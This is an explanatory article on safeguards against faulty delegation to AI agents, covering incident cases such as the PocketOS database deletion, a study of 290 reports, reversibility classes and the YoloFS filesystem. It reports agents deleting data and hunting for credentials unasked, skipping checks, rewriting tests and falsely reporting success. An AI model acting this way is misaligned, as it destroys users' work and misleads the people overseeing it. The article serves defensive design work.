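# Safeguards against faulty delegation to AI agents: clarifying questions, approval prompts, limited permissions and undo

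## How an honest instruction to an AI agent goes wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and using tools over many steps. The model is usually a large language model, which on its own can only take in and produce text. With tools, it can open files, run commands, query a database or send an email. Most agents in use today write software, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor, which have reached millions of users. People also give agents office chores, such as correcting the page numbers in a set of lecture notes.

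A tool call is one action by an agent, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. The model writes a request in a fixed format, naming the tool and the inputs, and the harness, the program around the model, carries it out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for agents that work on a user's computer. The user opens a session in a project folder and types a task. The harness sends the task to the model, which responds with a tool call. The harness runs the call and returns the result, and the model responds with the next call. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a session.

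On a personal computer, the agent normally works with the user's own privileges, so it can delete any file the user can. But the harness can refuse a tool call, or hold it and show the user an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse an action before it runs.

Faulty delegation is harm that follows from an instruction given in good faith but incomplete, ambiguous or misread. It differs from an attack, in which an outsider plants instructions for the agent to follow, and from misalignment, in which the agent pursues a goal of its own. Often the instruction is underspecified, which means that even with its context it does not settle which actions the user wants. People frequently give each other such instructions, usually without harm, because the colleague who receives them knows how the office works or asks. An agent may lack that knowledge and act without asking, and it can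 finish before the user notices.

### A request to "clean up old branches"

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a small example from the company's log of misbehaviour by its agents. It involves branches, which are separate lines of work in git, a program that developers use to keep the history of their code. A local branch exists on one developer's machine, while a remote branch is on a server, where colleagues may depend on it. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a text pattern to pick out the ones to remove, and issued a delete command.

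The request did not specify how old a branch had to be, whether branches created by colleagues counted or, most importantly, whether remote branches were included. Anthropic considers that the user may have meant only the local ones, and that so vague a request did not authorise a destructive step that nobody could reverse. Stopping at the list and showing it to the user would have taken very little effort.

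Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the case while introducing a feature meant to prevent such cases. The feature uses a second model, instead of a person, to allow or block the agent's actions. The examples Anthropic chose suit the feature, and nobody outside the company can check the log. Still, the entries describe faults in Anthropic's own product, and many similar accidents are public.

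The company attributes the deleted branches to overeager behaviour, in which the agent works towards the user's goal but takes a step the user would not have approved. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. The damage can look identical, but one way to tell them apart is to ask whether the user would have been content if everything the agent assumed about the files and machines had been true. The user would have been content in the case of an honest mistake, but would still object to an overeager action, because the agent had its facts right and lacked permission. The agent that deleted the branches had just listed them as remote branches, so it had no false belief about where they were that could excuse the deletion.

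Another entry in the log is more borderline. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a computing task on a cluster of machines. The agent looked up the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had asked for a cancellation, so the kind of action was right, but the agent guessed the target, which could have belonged to someone else. Other entries are clearer. One agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another saw a software release fail a preliminary check and tried again with an option that skipped the check.

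This distinction matters when choosing safeguards. The overeager agent has a cue to stop and ask, since nobody had mentioned remote branches. An agent with false information about the machine has no such cue because, as far as the agent has established, the action is exactly what the user ordered.

### Two accidents in 2026

Both faults occurred together on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix the mismatch, it deleted a volume,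 a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password when one program sends requests to another. It found one on the user's machine and sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on, and deleting it also removed the backups that PocketOS could see.

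According to Crane, he had created the token to add and remove custom domains (web addresses) through Railway's command-line tool, and the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. This fits the description in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on the hosting company's blog, of a long-lived token on the user's disk with access to everything in the account. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to a single project already existed, but conceded that this option was not obvious when creating a token. In both versions, the person who stored the token did not know that it could delete a database.

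When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that word suggests, because a model asked afterward to explain an action produces a plausible answer that may not match whatever led to the tool call. The deletion request itself is more reliable evidence. It identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits and contains neither "staging" nor "production", so a person who saw only that line could not have told which database it would delete.

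If the agent's answer is accurate, it made an honest mistake and also acted overeagerly. Had the volume belonged only to staging, Crane would have lost far less, but the agent would still have searched for a credential and deleted storage without telling anyone. Written rules did not prevent this. The agent quoted one that forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. The deletion was a request to a hosting company, not a git command, though the purpose of the rule plainly covers it. Crane concluded that instructions in a prompt are advice to the model, and that the systems the agent calls have to enforce the rules.

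The loss looked permanent for about two days. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old, and on the Saturday his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. He spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On the Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive said that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who haven't set up their own. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway now allows the same period when a program sends the command, as the agent did.

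An accident reported in September 2026 was closer to a pure mistake about which files an action would affect. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer working on software for analysing stock options told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, make and test its corrections on the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair tasks went smoothly. The eleventh required rebuilding the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. While deleting the old copy, the agent treated the pointers as ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted the files they pointed to. Of the roughly 55,550 files it deleted, about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were the developer's working files.

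According to the figures in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the deletion took 103 seconds. It also damaged the developer's git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost the files' stored contents. The story rests on one Reddit post, since deleted, so it is less certain than the PocketOS case, where the customer and the supplier agree on the main events. If it happened as told, the developer had stated the limit that mattered, and the agent's plan appeared to respect it. If the 614 folders had been real copies, the developer would have had no reason to complain. A more careful instruction would have had to mention the pointers, which the developer would have thought to do only after seeing the danger.

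### What 290 public reports contain

It takes many cases to show which faults recur. For the broadest collection so far, Zhong and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Iowa State University and Microsoft Research gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, where developers report software faults (205), and the rest from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). The team excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They analysed 100 reports by hand to settle the categories, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

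They looked for causes in the model that chose the action, the harness that ran it, and the user who was supposed to review it. One report can have several causes, so the counts add up to more than 290.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), of which wrong goal 76, wrong scope 50, incorrect use of a tool 27; instructions not followed (56); an attacker's instructions followed (21) |
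| Harness | 218 | Failed guardrails (147), of which shell commands outside the rules 77, filters blind to effects 52, ill-fitting sandbox 41; rigid policy (130) |
| User review | 105 | Actions approved automatically (80); approval prompts that did not show the effect (31) |

The researchers used "wrong goal" for agents that did something other than the task. Some deleted files that the user had asked them to archive or rename. Others, told to make a program pass its tests, rewrote the tests. "Wrong scope" covers agents that attempted the right task but went too far, as in the branches case. Another agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Wrong goals outnumber wrong scopes by about three to two, which is a problem for anyone relying on access restrictions. A restriction can keep an agent out of folders that have no part in the task, but it cannot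 help when the agent deletes files it was supposed to archive, because the task required access to them.

When an agent uses a tool incorrectly, it has often misjudged what its action will affect. One agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde (~). On many systems the tilde is also shorthand for the user's home directory. The agent failed to mark it as a literal character, so it deleted the home directory instead.

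The study's categories do not record whether the instruction was ambiguous. "Archive these files" is fairly clear, and in the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, the user had spelled out a rule that the model then ignored or lost. In 28 of those reports, the rule had dropped out of the model's working text when the harness shortened a long session, so a better model would not have helped. Clarifying questions would have prevented some of the 130 wrong actions, but the study does not show how many.

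The harness has the largest count even though it does not choose what to do, and it mostly fails by not stopping something. Harnesses commonly have three guardrails, and Zhong and colleagues found reports of all three failing. The first is a set of rules on the harness's built-in tools for reading, writing and deleting files. In 77 reports these rules failed because agents also have a shell, a text interface through which they can run almost any program. When a harness barred deletion through the built-in tool, the agent could still use the ordinary delete command in the shell.

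Harnesses therefore also block shell commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. These filters check a command's text rather than its effect, so a rule against the usual delete command doesn't block a line of Python that deletes the same file. Such filters failed in 52 reports.

The remaining guardrail is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. The 41 sandbox failures were of two kinds. In some, the sandbox blocked legitimate work such as building or testing a program. The harness then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and users who saw this offer often enough turned the sandbox off. In the others, the sandbox stayed on, but the agent damaged files inside it that it had permission to change.

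Rigid policy, a related problem, accounts for 130 cases. Harnesses mostly set fixed rules before the work starts, when nobody yet knows which files the task will need. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

In 80 of the 105 reports, users had let actions through automatically, many by turning on a setting that allows everything without asking. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval prompts as they accumulate, and note that a single session can produce hundreds of them. In 31 reports, the user could not have told from the command shown in the prompt what would happen to the files.

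The team also recorded what happened afterwards in the 207 reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. One reported "No problems occurred" directly after erasing a file. Another 21% acknowledged the damage and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, for instance by inventing test results or recovery steps. An agent's closing summary is therefore an unreliable way to learn of damage. Users noticed the problem at once in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, but that figure is inflated because people do not post about damage they have not discovered.

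Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial), 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. The 40% may be too high, because data reported as lost are sometimes recovered later. In the PocketOS accident, Crane's first post would have counted as a partial loss on the day it appeared, but the data were back a day later.

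Something similar happened to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to a message, reproduced in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026), saying that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a set of notes from 2023 and that nothing could restore them. But Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Some of the losses in the study may also have been recoverable from copies that nobody had yet found. Others cannot be reversed, such as the leak of a password.

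### Why the reports give no accident rate

Public reports can't show how often agents cause accidents, because they don't include the number of tasks agents carried out. They also aren't a fair sample of the accidents. A developer who loses an afternoon's work may not report it, while thousands of people may share a post about a wiped drive, and companies have reasons to stay quiet. These gaps also make it impossible to compare products reliably. Zhong and colleagues have 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but the difference could reflect the number of users, the way each company collects complaints, or real differences in safety. The choice of sources also skews which causes appear most often. About 70% of the reports are GitHub issues, where people go to complain about software, so one would expect many of them to involve faults in the harness. The researchers also have an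 interest in the findings, since they built a filesystem, YoloFS, to supply the control they find missing.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent was to blame. In October 2026 the Swedish version of the television contest *The Challenge* lost its finished edit weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the season. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be partly right if a person gave an agent access it should not have had, but a researcher classifying the incident would have to choose one cause.

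Not all 290 reports concern faulty delegation. The team classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which somebody had demonstrated a way to attack the agent, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. In 21 reports the model followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file or web page. These 21 can overlap with the 49 exploits, so subtracting both from the total would not give an accurate count of accidents. Exploits also make up nearly a quarter of the 207 reports behind the figures on awareness and recovery. The 68% of agents that carried on regardless therefore include some that an attacker had deceived, and agents in ordinary accidents may notice the damage somewhat more or less often.

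The collection is still useful for designing safeguards. Its 52 reports of filters that missed or misjudged the effect of a command are reason enough to add another safeguard to a filter on delete commands, even without knowing how often such filters fail.

### Four safeguards

The main safeguards against faulty delegation are clarifying questions, approval prompts, limited permissions and undo. Each suits a different failure, although any of them could have caught the error in the branches case.

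Clarifying questions are for underspecified instructions. An agent told to clean up old branches can ask whether to include remote ones, if it detects that the instruction leaves this open. In the case of the 614 folders, the instruction left nothing open, so a question about it would not have changed the outcome.

An approval prompt is meant to catch overeager actions, which are steps the agent decides to take that the user never requested. If someone at PocketOS had been asked to approve deleting a storage volume during a routine staging task, they would probably have refused. They would have been even more likely to refuse if the prompt had named the production database instead of giving an identifier.

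Limited permissions follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. They guard against actions that go beyond the task, whether the agent is overeager or mistaken, and they do not depend on anyone noticing in time. If Crane's token had only allowed managing domains, Railway would have rejected the agent's request. Limited permissions do not help when an agent deletes files it should have archived.

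The fourth safeguard, undo, is for harm that has already happened, including harm from an agent that pursued the wrong goal with proper access. It is the only one of the four that still works when the user wrote a clear instruction, the agent misapplied it and the reviewer clicked "allow". Dropbox reversed the harm for Baude without detecting that an agent was involved. It could not have done so if the agent had emailed the notes to his students.

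## Telling which actions can be undone

William Baude could restore his lecture notes from Dropbox himself, but Jer Crane needed Railway to restore his data. Anyone deciding what an agent may do without asking therefore needs to know what it would take to reverse each kind of action.

Relying on the agent to judge during a task whether an action can be undone would be unwise. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when not to act, found some that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. People can instead sort the actions in advance and have the harness look up each tool call before running it.

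### What exact restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exactly restoring the state before an agent's action. A version history or a copy made beforehand must contain that state in full. The agent's user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Crane's data met the condition about a record but not the one about writing it back. An audit log can have the same weakness if it shows a setting's old value to someone who doesn't have permission to change it. No backup can satisfy the condition about outsiders. If an agent publishes the wrong price list, the company can put the old one back in a minute, but customers may already have ordered at the wrong prices.

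From these conditions Waghmare and Sufi build five classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Listing the branches in a repository | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to a state the user accepts, at a limited and predictable cost | Creating a database table, which the user can delete again | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
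| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, passwords and availability also belong here | Deleting a storage volume that only the hosting company can restore | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, or destroys something that nobody can restore or make good | Emailing a document to a customer | Never act alone |

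The difference between R1 and R2 can be small. In the database program SQLite, deleting a newly created table usually returns the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remains. The earlier state is then not restored exactly, but few users would mind, which is why the class is called "compensable".

When a call has several effects, its class is that of the effect that is hardest to undo. The software treats any call it does not recognise as R4. An R4 action is still allowed if the user explicitly authorises it. The classes measure only recovery, not harm. A refundable charge can leave someone short of rent money for a week, while permanently deleting an empty temporary file harms nobody.

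The sorting is reliable only if the user knows what a call will affect. Deleting the test copy with the 614 folders would have looked safe.

### Why the name of the tool is not enough

Many tools can be harmless or destructive depending on their arguments, which are the inputs the agent supplies with the call. A file-editing tool may have a preview option that shows a change without making it (R0), but without that option the tool alters the file. A tool that passes commands to a database can look up one customer's record or delete every customer's records.

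Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool by its broadest effect and add rules that lower the class for particular arguments. The software checks the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an argument is missing or unfamiliar, the higher class applies.

They advise that a lowering rule should recognise a narrow form known to be harmless, not just check that dangerous words are absent. Zhong and colleagues documented the weakness of filters that look for dangerous words in shell commands. Even a database query that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, can write data by calling a function. People and models also overlook options. During the study, an AI assistant missed that a tool for searching a web page can save its results to a file, and proposed R0 for it.

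The software applied the rules as written in all 738 checks. The checks did not test whether the rules are right, because the expected answers came from those same rules.

An action's class can also depend on circumstances. Saving a copy first can lower a file edit to R1, provided the software confirms that the copy exists before the edit runs. If the copying fails, the edit keeps its higher class. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

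### Six calls, sorted

The following table applies the definitions to six common calls.

| Call | Class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | R0 | Nothing, but a later call that sends the contents to an outsider is R4 |
| Edit a file | R1 with a saved copy | R4 if no copy exists |
| Commit code (record a set of changes in git) | R1 | A merge in progress, which the usual undo does not fully restore |
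| Charge a card | R2 if a full refund is available at a known cost | R3 if the refund depends on someone else's decision; R4 if the money cannot come back |
| Email a customer | R4 | Nothing, since deleting the sent message does not make the customer forget it |
| Drop (delete) a database table | R4 | R3 if only the hosting company has a backup; R1 if the user can reload a full copy and nobody else relies on the table |

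Papers disagree about the card charge and the email. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a system for holding back agents' risky actions, agrees with the table that a refund can compensate for a charge but nothing can unsend an email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) counts an email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, but a settled payment as irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a scheme for agents that operate a computer through its screen, likewise accepts a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for running several agents on shared data, treats both external mail and payments as unrecoverable.

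Most of this disagreement is about what people will accept as a remedy. A correction is enough if an email gave the wrong meeting time, but it doesn't help if the email revealed a colleague's salary. The same tool sends both emails and a simple rule cannot distinguish them, so R4 is the safer class for email. For charges, the person setting up the agent can define an acceptable refund, including who pays the fee and how long the customer may have to wait.

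*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where an effect has been corrected but an outside consequence remains. For example, if a mistaken charge pushes a customer into overdraft, refunding it does not cancel the bank's fee.

Dropping a table is different because, as *CoAgent* points out, nothing can rebuild a database from the command that deleted it. The paper's tools therefore copy the structure and the rows before they delete anything. Even with a copy, dropping a table that a live service uses interrupts the service, and Waghmare and Sufi put changes to availability in R3.

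### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, published a study in November 2026 that includes a registry of 536 tools. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. In the registry, 333 tools (62%) are in R0, 31 (6%) in R1, 18 (3%) in R2, 39 (7%) in R3 and 115 (21%) in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4, the irreversible class.

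The registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, so its figure of a fifth is not the share of agents' actions that are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that share at 0.8%.

MCP already has its own labels, and using them would be much less work than building a registry. The maintainers' post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. A missing hint defaults to the riskier answer. None of the hints covers whether an undo exists, who could carry it out or what it would cost. Whoever runs the server supplies the hints and can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so the standard requires clients to distrust hints unless they come from trusted servers.

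Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools and was higher for 85 of them and lower for 33. All 13 compensable tools differed, because no combination of hints translates into R2, the compensable class. For 61 tools, the difference would have changed whether the user saw an approval prompt. Under the hints, 20 tools would have run without the prompt that their registry class requires, including ten that are classed as irreversible in the registry but read-only under the hints.

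The right label in those cases remains uncertain because the registry is a draft written with AI help. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries, rated 148 and set two aside for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. This was not an independent check. Sufi supplied the first nine ratings one at a time and approved the other 139, which an AI had proposed, in batches.

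The match of about half is also lower than a random sample would have given, because the review included every R1 and R2 tool, and these were the hardest to agree on. The review left 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools in their original classes, but only one of the 31 R1 tools. Weighted by the size of each class, agreement would be roughly 74%. The R1 result matters most to somebody setting permissions, because R1 is the class in which an agent may change things without asking.

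Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The registry classifies closing a support ticket only by whether the user can reopen it, even when closing it automatically notifies the ticket's followers. A reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure would choose R4.

### When restoring a file erases a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether the promised undo worked. Suppose an agent spoils one paragraph of a shared document, and a colleague then corrects a different paragraph. If the user restores the version from before the agent's edit, this removes the colleague's correction along with the agent's mistake.

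The researchers simulated this with four short text files. Eight tests included a later edit by a colleague, four in a separate paragraph from the agent's edit and four on the same line. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight. A more cautious method, which restores the file only if nobody has changed it since, saved the colleague's work every time but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what, worked best. It removed only the agent's edit when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but changed nothing and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line.

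Git and databases had the same problem. When a colleague committed after an agent, the usual command for going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. In SQLite, dropping a table the agent had created also erased a row somebody had added to it later. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that checked only for that match would have passed. A sound test of undo also has to include later work and check that it survives.

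Other failures depended on details that a label can easily leave out. When the agent committed code halfway through merging two branches, the documented undo restored the files but lost git's record that a merge was under way. The database's rollback command could not undo changes to existing rows, because the tool had already made them permanent. Saving the old value beforehand and restoring it only if the agent's value was still there worked, without overwriting later changes.

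Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text in an editor with formatting. The registry puts closing a tab in R3, and the reviewer chose R4. All these tests were small and checked claims that looked doubtful, so they do not show how often undo fails in practice. People and agents also made changes one after another in the tests, never at the same time.

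### Sorting did not reduce the number of prompts

Waghmare and Sufi found that such classes would not have spared users from approving harmless changes. Using recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, doing simulated office and customer service tasks, they counted how often a gate requiring approval for R2, R3 and R4 would have interrupted it. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required 1,904 approvals, about 1.6 per run. A plain rule requiring approval for every change but no reads would have required 1,895. Of the 770 harmless runs that succeeded, 119 would have needed no approval with the gate, compared with 118 under the plain rule.

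The gate also guards against data theft by treating some web visits as possible leaks. It would have stopped all 29 recorded attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, while the plain rule would have stopped 18. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads instead, the number of approval prompts on harmless runs fell to 1,891, so the five classes on their own saved four prompts.

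The contents of the runs make this result less surprising. The gate skips the prompt only for R1 changes, and customer service agents mostly change bookings, orders and accounts. Only one harmless call in the set was a file change that a saved copy could have moved into R1. Coding agents edit files often, so the classes might spare their users many more prompts, but the study had no recordings of coding agents.

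### Looking for an undo at run time

A registry fixes the class of each call before the agent starts. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead has the harness look for a way to undo each change when the agent proposes it. For each tool, a person first lists which other tools could reverse its effects and under what conditions. The harness then compares this list with the current records and tries to assemble a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed change.

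Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry. So does a tool that can reverse its own effect, such as one that changes the number of bags on a flight booking, but only if the necessary condition holds. A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* represents something like a cancellation fee. A step that uses up something irreplaceable or sends something outside scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. If *w* is 0.95, a loss of 0.1 gives 0.855 and the call goes ahead, while a loss of 0.2 gives 0.76 and POLAR blocks it.

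The team tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom service, and it raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. The clearest gains were on airline tasks, where four of the weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail it often lowered scores. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and the calls POLAR blocked most often for that model were returns and exchanges. A customer may well want a return that nobody can reverse, so blocking irreversible actions without asking can stop the agent from doing what the customer wants.

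It is also doubtful that the search caused the airline gains. Kang and colleagues tested a variant that allowed only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet this variant gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. POLAR also never carries out the undo sequence it finds. The sequence is a hypothesis based on written descriptions of the tools, and it could fail in the same ways as the git and database procedures.

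### What the agent believes and what it has changed

Zhai and colleagues consider a user who changes their mind while the agent is working. They divide the agent's state into the epistemic state, which is everything in its context, including its instructions, its beliefs and the results it has seen, and the world state, which is what its actions have changed outside the agent. A harness can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting off the end of the conversation, but it can roll back the world state only as far as the agent's actions can be undone.

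Correcting or rolling back an agent's context does not undo its actions, and confusing the two leads to errors. At PocketOS, correcting the agent's belief that the volume belonged only to staging would not have restored the volume. If an agent's context is rolled back to before it sent an email, it has no record of the email and may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, lists such duplicates among the known failures and found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any means of rollback.

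Restoring an agent's files does not undo all of its actions. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that returns an agent's workspace to an earlier point, does not reverse network requests or calls to outside services when it rewinds a session. If the workspace is a git repository, the agent's commits also remain in the history even though the files return to their earlier state.

Zhai and colleagues argue from this division that no better planner or model can avoid the burden of an action that needs compensation, or reverse one that cannot be compensated for. This follows from how they define the classes, but it means in practice that improving the tools can make recovery possible where improving the model cannot. They propose measuring a task by the share of its available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. That share is easy to calculate, but it ignores how often the agent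 uses each tool. An agent with an email tool it never uses scores worse than one without, although both leave the world in the same state.

To handle a change of mind, their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction, goes back to just before it, reverses or compensates for what came after, and continues from there. They compared this with four other responses in 1,008 simulated runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, and a judging model rated its results 3.07 out of 5. Undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance, but discarded 11.4 completed actions per run instead of 0.8. The tools were simulated and already labelled with the correct class, so the runs did not test the effect of mislabelled actions.

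## Building undo and rollback

A file edit can be reversed only if the earlier version was saved, and a hotel booking can be cancelled only if the confirmation number was recorded. Undo therefore has to be in place before the agent starts. On the user's own computer, software can hold changes back until the user accepts them, or save a snapshot after every command. Other companies' systems rarely allow either, so the harness has to delay an action or cancel it afterward with a second one.

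### Why Git and ordinary backups are not enough

Many developers already have a git history and a regular backup. Some of the easily repaired cases that Zhong and colleagues collected needed only a git command. But git can restore only files the developer has committed, and only as they were at the last commit. It doesn't cover files outside the project or files set to be ignored, which often include passwords and large data files. In 42% of the reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, the harm reached outside the project.

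Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete or overwrite. Backups can have the same weakness, as the PocketOS accident showed. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent has no credentials for deleting it, so at least one copy should be kept under a separate account.

Some filesystems (the software an operating system uses to store and find files) can take snapshots of a whole disk. Restoring a snapshot brings back what the agent deleted, but it may also discard any changes the user made after it was taken.

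### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem, to close these gaps. It sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary filesystem, so every attempt to read or change a file passes through it, however the agent words the command.

Its first mechanism is staging. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. For each file name, it records whether to show the agent a staged version, an original or nothing. A file that the agent deletes disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can commit the changes (apply them to the real files), discard them or leave them staged for later. The agent cannot commit changes itself.

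YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so a user can reverse one bad command without discarding the whole session, as staging alone would require. It shows the agent what each command changed, and if the agent sees something unexpected, it can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes so that the user can inspect them later and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake. Snapshots add little overhead because YoloFS copies a file only when the agent next writes to it. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary filesystem, except that committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

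Staging and snapshots can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access to files. The user can give any file or folder one of five rules: allow everything, allow reading only, ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny. A folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. When a rule requires asking, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the file, the operation and the program's name. The user can save the answer as a lasting rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. Because YoloFS asks while the task is running, users don't have to predict which files it will need.

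Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a build command, which turns source code into a working program and may run scripts that come with downloaded components. One such script tries to read the user's SSH key, a secret file that lets its holder log in to other computers, and to alter a settings file. An ordinary approval prompt would show only a routine build command. YoloFS lets the build start without a prompt, but when the script tries to open the key, YoloFS stops the script and asks the user about that file, and the user refuses access.

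The altered settings file is only staged. After the command, the agent sees both the blocked read and the staged change, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different component. The component in this example is malicious, but YoloFS would treat a badly written script the same way. If the user had allowed the read, restoring a snapshot could not have made the key secret again.

### What the tests of YoloFS found

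The researchers prepared 11 small projects and asked agents to run a routine command in each. Every command also did hidden damage; one supposed code formatter, for example, deleted documentation. Some commands were readable scripts, while others were compiled programs whose source code was unavailable. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, caused the damage in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects without any hint to look for it.

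In the remaining three, Claude Code saw the changes and considered them part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new location and then deleted the original folder, which the agent took for normal deployment. An installer overwrote the project's settings with defaults, and a repair tool reset two configuration files. The original files survived because YoloFS had only staged the changes. A user who trusted the agent's judgment that the installer's changes were safe would have committed them. No people took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether a user would have noticed the damage before committing it.

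Those three cases are the closest to faulty delegation. An agent can correct damage it didn't expect, such as a formatter deleting files. But the agent that deleted remote branches meant to delete them, so a list of the deleted branches would not have alerted it to a mistake. Protection against overeager actions and misread instructions comes from staging changes and having a person review them.

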